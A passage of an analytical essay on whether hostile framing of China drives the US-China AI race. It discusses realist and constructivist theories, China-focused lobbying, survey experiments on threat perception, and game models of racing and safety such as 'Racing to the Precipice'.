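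Anthropic's commercial interests also bear on its credibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for everyone. The Decoder reports accusations that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition, and notes its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's reply that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

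The objection is stronger against some of his proposals than others. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm, so its claims about them deserve the most suspicion. Outside evaluators and mandatory waiting periods would constrain Anthropic too, although a rule that slows everyone equally also protects whoever is ahead.

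## The case that incentives drive the race whatever is said of the rival

Hostile framing would matter little if governments and companies had reasons to race that don't depend on what anyone says about the rival. Structural realism, a school of international relations theory, offers one such reason, and the market for AI offers another.

### What states can count

Structural realists explain what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them. The best known are Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* appeared in 1979, and John Mearsheimer. Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, a reply to Mearsheimer, restates the five assumptions behind the theory:

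1. No authority stands above states.
2. States have some ability to attack one another.
3. No state can be completely certain of another's intentions.
4. States want to survive.
5. States act rationally.

In an explainer that cites Waltz, the Washington think tank Defense Priorities (2024) draws the usual conclusion that each state must acquire the power to defend itself. It reasons that no state can safely rely on goodwill, because there is no world police force and nobody can be sure what other states intend.

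On this reasoning, even if China's leaders praised the United States for ten years, prudent American officials would still track how many AI chips China has, because friendly leaders can change their minds or lose office, and their successors would inherit the computing clusters. Hostile descriptions of the rival would mostly be a by-product of the build-up.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that American worry about China doesn't rise and fall with the gap between the two countries' AI, as it should if officials respond to capabilities. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A realist could reply that rational states also worry about future power,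 which may depend on energy, factories and talent. Qian thinks many of China's supposed advantages in these areas do little for frontier AI. Even so, officials might be misjudging China's capabilities, which would not require any hostile framing.

Chip sales are harder for a realist to explain. A government that cared only about relative power would not sell its rival the means to catch up, but the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. They also see less secrecy and technology control than in the nuclear arms race. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes an earlier reversal, on the weaker H20 chip, to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang argued, much as David Sacks did, that America gains if China depends on American chips,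 but his company also had a commercial interest in selling them.

### Racing without a foreign rival

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the actual race to AGI is mostly among companies headquartered in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer to the same government and profess broadly the same democratic values, so a clash between democracy and autocracy can't explain why they race each other.

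*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an AI race among three identical companies, with no foreign country involved. The companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company that goes faster gets its payoff sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of all three companies, but it considers only its own loss when choosing its speed.

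| | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all three | 69 months | about 6% |

If Gan removes the contest for the prize but still lets each company ignore the harm to the others, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12%. That closes more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. The share depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest makes less difference if the companies already have to count all the harm, and averaged over both orders it closes 65% of the gap.

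The size of the prize matters a great deal. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth as much as everything else the three companies have at stake combined, and each company uses half its computing power for research. If the prize is worth only as much as what one company otherwise has at stake, each uses about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 49%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows that commercial rivalry alone could sustain a dangerous race, but because none of these numbers was measured, it can't show how much of the actual race that rivalry explains.

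Even if companies race because they compete for revenue, hostile framing of a rival state might help keep the race going by making governments less willing to stop it. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, and in practice a government would probably have to impose that rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that fear of falling behind has become a powerful political argument against regulating AI. It cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

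Gan also suggests that every company publish its findings immediately, so that none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This remedy has a similar problem, because foreign rivals could read the findings too, and a government that regards the rival state as hostile would be unlikely to allow publication.

### Five warheads and five hundred

Wendt's best-known objection to structural realism is that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. Crudely, the threat is the number of weapons times the chance that each is used against America. The North Korean weapons are then the greater threat only if Washington thinks each is more than 100 times as likely to be used, and it can't get that ratio from counting weapons.

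Wendt is a constructivist, who thinks shared ideas shape what states want and how they interpret each other's power. He accepts all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions but denies that fear and power politics follow from them. He argues that uncertainty about other states makes an attack possible but not likely, and compares it to his own uncertainty about whether he will be safe walking to class.

In his view, relations between states depend on what they have learned to expect from one another. States that assume the worst of each other end up in a security dilemma. Others form what he calls a security community, in which they trust each other to settle disputes without war. The United States and Canada have no world police force above them, but he does not find it credible that only a balance of arms keeps the peace between them. He adds that realists concede the point whenever they use nationalism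 or ideology to explain a particular conflict.

One of his examples is Stephen Walt, who kept much of realism but changed its account of what states respond to. Wikisum's *Walt*, a set of student notes, summarises his balance-of-threat theory as holding that states balance against threats, and that a threat depends on proximity and intentions as well as power. On this theory, Washington should worry more about a Chinese computing cluster than about an equally large British one. Hostile framing can matter here because it may change what officials think the rival intends, but a powerful enough neighbour could be alarming even if it seemed friendly.

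Wendt's example doesn't show that words matter much. Washington trusts Britain because of decades of alliance, and a few angry speeches would not make British submarines frightening. Wendt himself emphasises conduct. States that militarise lead others to arm, and states that reassure, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s, can change what others expect of them. Calling the CCP's aims illegitimate is one kind of hostile conduct, but Beijing may care much more about a ban on chips.

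Wendt also doesn't think a hostile relationship is easy to change just because people made it. Each side's expectations can reinforce the other's, and sometimes no single state can break the pattern. He credits the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev with seeing that his own country's practices sustained the Cold War. But he agrees with Mearsheimer that Soviet nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety while he tried something else. A state that is behind in AI and fears a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage might feel it has no such margin.

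### If the hostile talk stopped tomorrow

Suppose leaders and companies in both countries dropped all hostile talk tomorrow but kept their chips, budgets and export rules. The theories imply different futures:

| Theory | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Structural realism | Both governments keep building, because the other side's clusters are still there |
| Commercial rivalry | American companies keep racing each other, and their lobbyists find another argument against regulation |
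| Balance of threat | Fear eases if officials conclude that the rival's intentions have changed, but its power still worries them |
| Constructivism | Little changes unless friendlier acts follow, in which case the rivalry itself could fade |

All four allow for little change in the first few months, so we could not learn which was right from a brief truce in rhetoric. After several years of friendly words and conduct, a race still going at full speed would be evidence against Wendt, and a race that had faded even though both sides were as capable as before would be evidence against the structural realists.

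### The China argument in lobbying

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used talk of a race with China. Liu told much of this history in Transformer. After China published its AI plan in 2017, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS warned in a sponsored magazine article of a contest at least as important as the space race. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group, was writing about an "AI arms race" narrative and found that its loudest promoters were mostly in the tech industry and the American defence establishment.

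Companies soon used the argument to support particular requests. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they called for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned of China's progress and recommended more spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in 2022.

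Tech companies and investors also used the argument to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 letter to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures had paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, repeats WIRED's figure of about $5,000 for a TikTok video, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in the story.

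Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The chip debate fits her description, since Anthropic cited competition with China to argue for tighter export controls and Nvidia cited it to argue for looser ones. Talk of China is unlikely to determine policy if it can be used to support opposite policies.

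But Anthropic and Nvidia made different claims about China. Anthropic argued from what an autocracy would do with powerful AI, while Nvidia argued that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Nvidia's argument assumes a competitor, but it doesn't depend on that competitor having bad values. The contrast is therefore good evidence that talk of a race can be used to support almost any policy, but weaker evidence that talk of the rival's values can.

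Hostile framing can influence policy even when companies use it to get what they already want. OpenAI would presumably want looser copyright rules if China did not exist, but the framing may still have helped persuade officials to grant other wishes like that one. Lobbyists evidently expect the argument to work, or they would not pay for it, but they could be wrong. The contracts don't show that it worked, because the Pentagon might have bought AI anyway. A better test would compare similar proposals that companies promoted with and without mentioning China, whereas Liu's history mostly collects cases in which somebody used the argument.

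The authors are not neutral. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race narrative a dangerous fiction, and Hashim edits Transformer. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where she works. The foundation has close links with Anthropic and funded two institutes that she lists among the likely influences on Biden's China policy. The funding doesn't obviously favour her conclusions, since some of them are awkward for her funder.

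Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes much further than Liu, who grants that some people who tell the story believe it. It says the evidence seems to show that the China threat is "nothing more than a performative manipulation". That is hard to reconcile with what Axios reported in January 2025. In background conversations, Biden's senior officials were blunter than in public, and told its reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Officials may perform for reporters too, but these officials seem to have believed what they said. Lobbyists may have influenced which measures such officials chose more than whether they feared China.

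## Do beliefs about a rival's values change threat assessment?

Both critics and defenders of hostile framing assume that people fear a rival more when they think badly of its values, but they disagree about whether the fear is justified. Structural realists come close to saying that officials judge rivals only by their weapons, factories and computing clusters. If that were true, calling a rival's values hostile could not make officials more afraid. Political scientists can test the assumption on members of the public by describing the same weapons to everyone and changing only the description of the government that owns them.

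### The same weapons under two governments

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran an experiment within opinion polls in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about an imaginary country that was close to developing nuclear weapons and was randomly described as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then said whether they would support military strikes against it.

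People were substantially less willing to attack the democracy than an autocracy that was identical in every other way, including its weapons. Follow-up questions suggested this was because they found the democracy less threatening and thought attacking it was less moral. The form of government had much less effect on how costly they expected an attack to be, or how likely to fail.

Wendt compared British and North Korean warheads, but America has a long history with both countries. The experiment used an imaginary country, with which America has no history, so it is better evidence that the form of government matters by itself.

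The experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of speeches and lobbying letters. Respondents read a plain description, "not a democracy", rather than anything like Lehane's warning about "autocratic, authoritarian AI". Harsher words might or might not add to the effect. Most Americans also presumably know already that China is not a democracy, so an official who repeats it gives them no new information.

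### Race or form of government

Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy proposed in 2025 that Americans who hear that a country is a democracy picture a mostly white population and hesitate to attack the country for that reason. If they are right, some of the fear of autocratic rivals is racial prejudice, which would support the claim in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that the AI race narrative is deeply racialised.

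Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, went back to the data and disagreed. They write the total effect of the word "democracy" on support for war as

α × β + γ

where α is how much the word makes people think the country is white, β is how much thinking so changes their support for war, and γ is everything else the word does. If either α or β is zero, the racial path contributes nothing, however large the other is.

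The evidence for α is thin. In an earlier survey, people wrote down at least five things about the imaginary country. Tomz and Weeks checked hundreds of these entries, and none mentioned skin colour. When asked directly, about 16% of people who had read about a democracy guessed that it was probably mostly white, compared with 6% of people who had read about an autocracy. The word "democracy" therefore makes people more likely to guess that a country is mostly white, but most people who read it don't assume this.

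Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy ran an experiment for β that told some respondents the race of the country's population as well as its form of government. The word "democracy" lowered support for strikes by 0.31 points on their scale when the text didn't mention race, and by 0.25 points when it did. That difference could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear in about three out of four experiments even if specifying race had no effect (p = 0.74). Support for attacking white and nonwhite countries did not differ significantly either. Race also didn't matter more to respondents who scored high on ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own culture is superior.

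Tomz and Weeks were defending their own earlier finding, but they used their opponents' data and mostly the tests their opponents had promised in advance to run. A bigger worry is that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. In a second, larger survey, describing the country as nonwhite seemed to weaken the effect of democracy, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

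A study that uses an imaginary country also can't show much about stereotypes of a particular real one. Americans who worry about Chinese AI already have some idea of what the people building it are like. The reanalysis is good evidence that form of government affects threat assessment independently of race, but it doesn't show how much racial stereotypes add to the fear of China in particular.

### When good news doesn't reassure

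The political scientist Ole Holsti wrote the best-known study of how a leader's beliefs about a rival's values affect how he interprets its behaviour. He examined statements about the Soviet Union by John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Holsti found that even conciliatory Soviet acts did not improve Dulles's opinion of the country, and that Dulles took them as proof of weakness or bad faith. Critics of the AI race narrative expect the same of people who already see China as hostile.

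Dulles's way of reasoning isn't always a mistake. Suppose an official is 80% sure that a rival is hostile, and the rival then offers to open its data centres to inspectors. If the official thinks a peaceful state would make such an offer 60% of the time and a hostile state 30% of the time, the offer should lower his estimate to about 67%. If he thinks a hostile state would make the offer just as often, to buy time, he should stay at 80%.

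An official who explains away every friendly act in this way would never find out if he were wrong. Holsti's study shows that one Secretary of State reasoned like this about one rival, but it can't show how common the habit is. A Secretary of State also has reasons to sound more suspicious in public than he is, such as keeping allies from relaxing.

A popular remedy is perspective-taking, or imagining a situation from the other side's point of view. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, this idea has informed the foreign policy of recent Democratic US administrations. For example, an American who imagines how US chip controls look from Beijing might realise that a new Chinese computing cluster could be defensive.

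Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, tested the remedy of imagining the rival's point of view with experiments in China and the United States. Its effect depended on what people already believed. That makes sense, because people imagine a rival's thinking using their own ideas about the rival. Someone who thinks Chinese leaders are frightened may soften after imagining their perspective, while someone who thinks they want to dominate may become more alarmed.

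If so, asking officials to be more empathetic won't undo a hostile picture of the rival, and could strengthen it. Abbe (2026), a monograph on how Americans and Chinese tend to perceive the world and each other, also warns of risks in relying on perspective-taking. Its foreword recommends that American policymakers learn more about how people in China and East Asia think, to avoid "mirror imaging", the assumption that the other side reasons as they do. Defenders of talking about a rival's values could fairly cite this, because officials who refuse to discuss cultural and political differences can also misread a rival, by assuming that it wants what they would want in its place.

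### Power and groups

Apart from any beliefs about the rival, a sense of power inflates perceived threat, according to Caleb Pomeroy, who co-wrote the race study. Most people would expect the opposite, since a strong country has less to fear. If he is right, this might help explain why, by Qian's account, people in Washington keep worrying about China even when evaluations put American models ahead. A growing American lead in AI could then make Americans more fearful, whatever anyone says about the CCP.

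Officials also rarely assess threats alone. Kertzer and his co-authors ran a large experiment that compared how individuals and groups judged an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Groups gave significantly higher initial estimates and revised them less after receiving new information. Resolve differs from hostility, since a state can be determined to defend itself and want nothing more. But if groups judge hostility the same way, a first briefing that describes a rival as hostile would be harder to correct in a cabinet meeting than in a survey of individuals.

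Words can also affect a rival's public. During the trade war between the United States and China, Quek and others tested "win frames", which present a retreat as a victory. These frames made backing down less politically damaging for the Chinese government at home. But when the United States used the same frames, it could undermine Beijing's effort to calm the dispute, even if the United States was the one backing down.

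This result gives some support to a Chinese participant's complaint in Shanghai about the opening line of the American AI plan. But neither that line nor the win frames attacked China's values. A Chinese public that dislikes American boasting might react more or less strongly to being called authoritarian.

### An experiment on AI from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, directly tested messages about an AI race. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more, and each of the other groups also read one short news article.

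| Message of the article | Person quoted | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | None found |
| The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Less support for military AI |
| The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should be used for the good of all | Stephen Hawking | None found |

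Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

The first message's failure supports only limited conclusions. The comparison group had also just read about a race with China, so an article about staying ahead may have told its readers little that was new. The message also tested competitive framing rather than criticism of a rival's values, and a message about Chinese surveillance or repression might have worked better.

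The third message, Hawking's article, warned of the same catastrophic war as Musk's but had no measurable effect. This is evidence against the claim that warnings of war reliably reduce support for an arms race. Musk may have been more persuasive in 2018, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have distracted readers from the danger.

The size of Musk's effect is also unclear. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% drop in support for military AI without giving a unit. If 60% of the comparison group had agreed with the statement about military AI, a drop of 27 percentage points would leave 33%, while a 27% relative drop would leave about 44%. The number could also mean an average drop of 0.27 points on the agreement scale, as if 27 in every 100 people had moved down one step, such as from strong to mild agreement.

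The last reading seems the most likely. In their summary, Zhang and Dafoe write that the message "slightly decreases" support, which would be an odd description of a 27-point fall. They also report other survey results as points on a scale. If this reading is right, the most effective message in the experiment had a modest effect, and the message about staying ahead of China had a smaller one.

Most respondents did not see investing in military AI and cooperating with China as opposites. The correlation between their answers on the two policies was −0.05 overall and only −0.12 among people who read Musk's warning (*Appendix C*). A correlation of −1 would mean that everyone who liked one policy disliked the other to the same degree. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

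Another survey question, which comes closer to values, asked respondents how likely the two countries were to cooperate on several problems. The average estimate was highest, at 48%, for making AI systems act on human values, and lowest, at 40%, for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Zhang and Dafoe find the low figure unsurprising because the two governments take different positions on human rights. Their explanation is plausible, but eight points is a small gap, and people may expect governments not to cooperate on surveillance, whatever those governments' values.

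### Recent polls

Americans have since heard much more about competition with China, but none of the more recent polls of their views randomly assigned respondents to different descriptions of China. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a Gallup survey in which 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. When asked about a scenario in which other nations developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against.

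That is a rise of 14 percentage points, though the question did not name the other nations or mention anyone's values. This suggests that a rival's capability is enough to change minds, as structural realists would expect, but respondents may have assumed the other nations were hostile. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. Many may have imagined China or Russia when they read "other nations", and they might have answered differently if the question had named Canada.

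RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead in AI and how concerned they would be if China led. On each question, 72% answered 6 or more. People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were not clearly more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

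RAND infers that the worry comes from people's wider views of China and has little to do with AI itself. This is the most direct support in the polls for the idea that beliefs about a rival shape how threatening its technology seems. But "wider views of China" could include its economy, army and factories as well as its political values. The survey also asked people to rate their own familiarity with AI, and someone who has used a chatbot may be no better at judging what a Chinese lead in AI would mean than someone who hasn't.

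Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) lets us compare beliefs about capability with the desire to win. In June 2026, 36% of the 3,488 adults surveyed said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were level, and a third were not sure. Model evaluations show that the United States is ahead.

If beliefs about capability drove people's attitudes to the race, the people most convinced that China was ahead should have cared most about American leadership, unless they had given up hope. The party figures run the other way:

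| | China is more advanced | American leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 43% | 34% |

The same is true of men and women. Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead (41% against 31%), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36% against 50%). So something besides perceived capability must be influencing these attitudes. It could be a more negative view of the CCP, but it could also be national pride, enthusiasm for technology or loyalty to a president who talks about global dominance. Pew did not ask about China's values in these questions, so its figures can't separate those explanations.

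Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a poll of 2,702 registered voters that Change Research conducted in April 2026. When asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if China might take the lead. Republicans supported regulation less than other voters did, but more of them favored it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned the possible downside.

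These results are consistent with RAND's, because voters can fear a Chinese lead and still fear unregulated AI more. RAND asked how much people cared about leading, not what they would give up for it. In an earlier Change Research poll, from March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

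The critics' argument depends on enough powerful people believing that avoiding defeat justifies large risks. Most voters in these polls do not seem to believe this, even after years of talk about a race with China. But a question about losing the lead makes the loss sound fairly mild. Voters might have chosen differently if Change Research had asked them to imagine China gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or the CCP ruling permanently.

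### From voters to officials

Polls of the public can't show how a president or a national security adviser assesses a threat. Officials have classified reports, colleagues who argue with them and long experience of particular rivals, so a few hostile sentences may sway them less than they sway survey respondents. But officials hear such sentences every day, often from people they trust, and they work in the kind of groups that Kertzer found slow to change their minds.

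Officials also face consequences, while someone who supports a hypothetical air strike in a poll risks nothing. Laboratory race games give players some stake in the outcome, but the players don't command real armies or research labs.

The public could still influence policy indirectly. If voters reward toughness towards China, a politician who privately thinks the threat is exaggerated may act as though it were real. The polls suggest that voters would also reward safety rules, but few politicians have tested which they would reward more.

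### An experiment that would separate power from values

Tomz and Weeks varied a country's form of government but kept its weapons the same, while Gallup varied whether other nations had the weapons and didn't mention their governments. To find out how much each matters for AI, an experiment would have to vary both at once. It should also separate information about a rival's values from hostile language, because defenders of the hostile framing say they are only reporting facts.

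Researchers could randomly give people one of six descriptions of a foreign country. The country's AI would be twelve months behind America's in three of them and level with it in the other three. Within each set of three, one description would leave out the country's political system, and another would describe it factually, for instance by explaining how the police use facial recognition. The third would present the same facts in hostile language, as proof of an alien and illegitimate regime.

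Everyone would then estimate the chance that the country would use a lead in AI to coerce others. These invented averages illustrate one possible result:

| | Nothing about values | Facts about values | Same facts, hostile language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months behind | 30% | 40% | 41% |
| Level with America | 45% | 60% | 61% |

Here both capability and values raise the threat assessment, but hostile language adds almost nothing to the effect of the facts. Defenders could say that people were responding to the information and that softer wording would not have calmed them. If the last column were 55% and 75% instead, the language itself would be making people more afraid, and the critics would have a strong case against it. If all three columns were the same, the structural realists would be right, at least about the people in the experiment.

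A second set of questions would cover whether people wanted to respond to the threat by developing AI faster, shortening safety tests, guarding models against theft or negotiating inspections. The answers would show whether people who ended up more frightened also wanted to move faster. Finally, everyone would read that the country had offered to accept inspections, and could then revise their estimates. If hostile language made people less willing to do so, it would encourage the habit that Holsti found in Dulles.

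The experiment would need thousands of participants. If half of one group wants faster development, researchers would need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in another group, or about 2,300 for all six descriptions. To detect a rise of only 5 points, they would need more than 9,000 in total. They could recruit that many members of the public in both China and the United States, if the Chinese authorities allowed it, but not that many officials. A study of officials would have to drop some of the descriptions or settle for detecting only large effects.

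The researchers would also have to decide whether to name the country. They can control everything respondents know about an imaginary country, but respondents have held opinions about China for years, so descriptions of it may have little effect on them. Testing this would still be useful, because politicians who use hostile language about China are speaking to people who already have those opinions. But reading one short text isn't equivalent to hearing a decade of speeches, and researchers can't randomly assign some people to go a decade without hearing them.

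## What game models say about hostility and safety

If hostile descriptions make leaders more afraid of a rival, that fear might lead them to build AI less safely. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility with mathematical models, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on two governments racing to superintelligence. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that several later ones build on.

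### A race with a known gap

Suppose two teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

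A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks the rival's victory would be. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the highest chance of disaster the team would accept to win when its rival would otherwise be certain to win safely.

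Now suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can finish first only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, the probability that its AI works. If it concedes, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader takes more care than this, the laggard overtakes it. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with a short explanation in place of the algebra.

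With a gap of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.8 reduces the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces that chance from 50% to zero. In this model, slightly better relations would help mild rivals much more than bitter enemies. Doubling the gap has the same effect as halving enmity, which fits the argument that a large lead makes a race safer.

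These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows whether the American lead over China is 0.2 on this scale. The risks are high partly because the model assumes that a team with no precautions will certainly cause a disaster.

### Whose enmity matters

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. The following extension to unequal enmity is not in their paper. The equation describes the laggard's choice, so the e in Δ/e is the laggard's enmity. The leader's enmity doesn't affect the result, because even a leader that doesn't mind losing would rather win with safety s than let the laggard win with the lower safety s − Δ.

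When the gap between the leader and the laggard is 0.2, a leader with an enmity of 1 can build its AI in complete safety if the laggard's enmity is 0.2. If the two swap enmity levels, the chance of disaster is 80%.

If the United States is ahead, Beijing's view of an American victory matters more than Washington's view of a Chinese one. American speeches about the CCP would be dangerous mainly if they convinced Chinese leaders that losing would be terrible for them. Amodei's talk of disrupting autocracies from the inside might do that. Chinese state media could have the same effect by telling Chinese officials that America wants to hold their country down.

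This result depends on the higher score always winning. If the laggard could win by luck, the leader would also gain by cutting safety, and the leader's enmity would matter too.

### If the rival's victory really would be terrible

Enmity is an assumption of the model, whether or not it is justified. If a laggard correctly believes that the leader's victory would be as bad as a disaster, it isn't making a mistake when it cuts corners on safety, because a disaster would leave it no worse off than losing the race. In that case, softer language could make the race safer only by misleading the laggard.

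The leader must also judge how hostile the laggard is, and hostile framing may influence that judgement. For an example that again goes beyond the paper, suppose the gap is 0.2, and the leader guesses the laggard's enmity and chooses its own safety level. The laggard sees this choice and decides whether to overtake.

| | Leader guesses 0.3 | Leader guesses 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's enmity is 0.3 | Leader finishes first, 33% chance of disaster | Leader finishes first, 78% chance of disaster |
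| Laggard's enmity is 0.9 | Laggard finishes first, 53% chance of disaster | Leader finishes first, 78% chance of disaster |

If the laggard is only mildly hostile, an exaggerated warning more than doubles the chance of disaster, because the leader cuts safety to hold off a challenge the laggard would not have mounted. If the laggard is very hostile, an accurate warning stops the laggard from winning but still raises the chance of disaster from 53% to 78%.

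The leader wins safely 22% of the time with the accurate warning, while the laggard wins safely 47% of the time without it. The leader should prefer the warning only if its enmity, or how much it minds losing, is above about 0.52. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster can therefore accept everything in this model and still want officials to hear the worst about the CCP.

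*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says it is probably unrealistic to assume enmity so high that states consider defeat as bad as catastrophe, because they would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. The slogan "Better dead than Red" suggests that some people disagree.

Enmity also depends on how bad people think a disaster would be. An official who rates the rival's victory at 50 points of harm and a disaster at 100 has an enmity of 0.5. If new evidence leads him to rate a disaster at 250, his enmity falls to 0.2, even though his opinion of the rival hasn't changed. With a gap of 0.2, that drop in enmity would be enough to remove the danger.

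*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two states that either race, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If leaders think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each state does better to pause. Hostility is part of the model's "winner's advantage", and the smaller this advantage is, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a joint pause to be stable.

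But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that greater danger doesn't deter racing when nearly all the benefits go to the winner. The greater danger even widens the range of conditions in which rational competitors deploy AI that they expect to leave them worse off. So warnings about AI's dangers can't be relied on to offset hostility towards the rival.

Sharing the winnings is another way to make defeat more bearable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model with a promise by the winning company to give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1 and companies consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, pledging half the profits reduces effective enmity to about 0.63, and pledging nine-tenths reduces it to about 0.16. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster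 falls from 80% to 68% under the smaller pledge and to zero under the larger one.

States would find such a promise harder to trust. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that even a winning company might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise, and a rival that thinks that state's values are alien would expect it to.

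### The laggard's gamble

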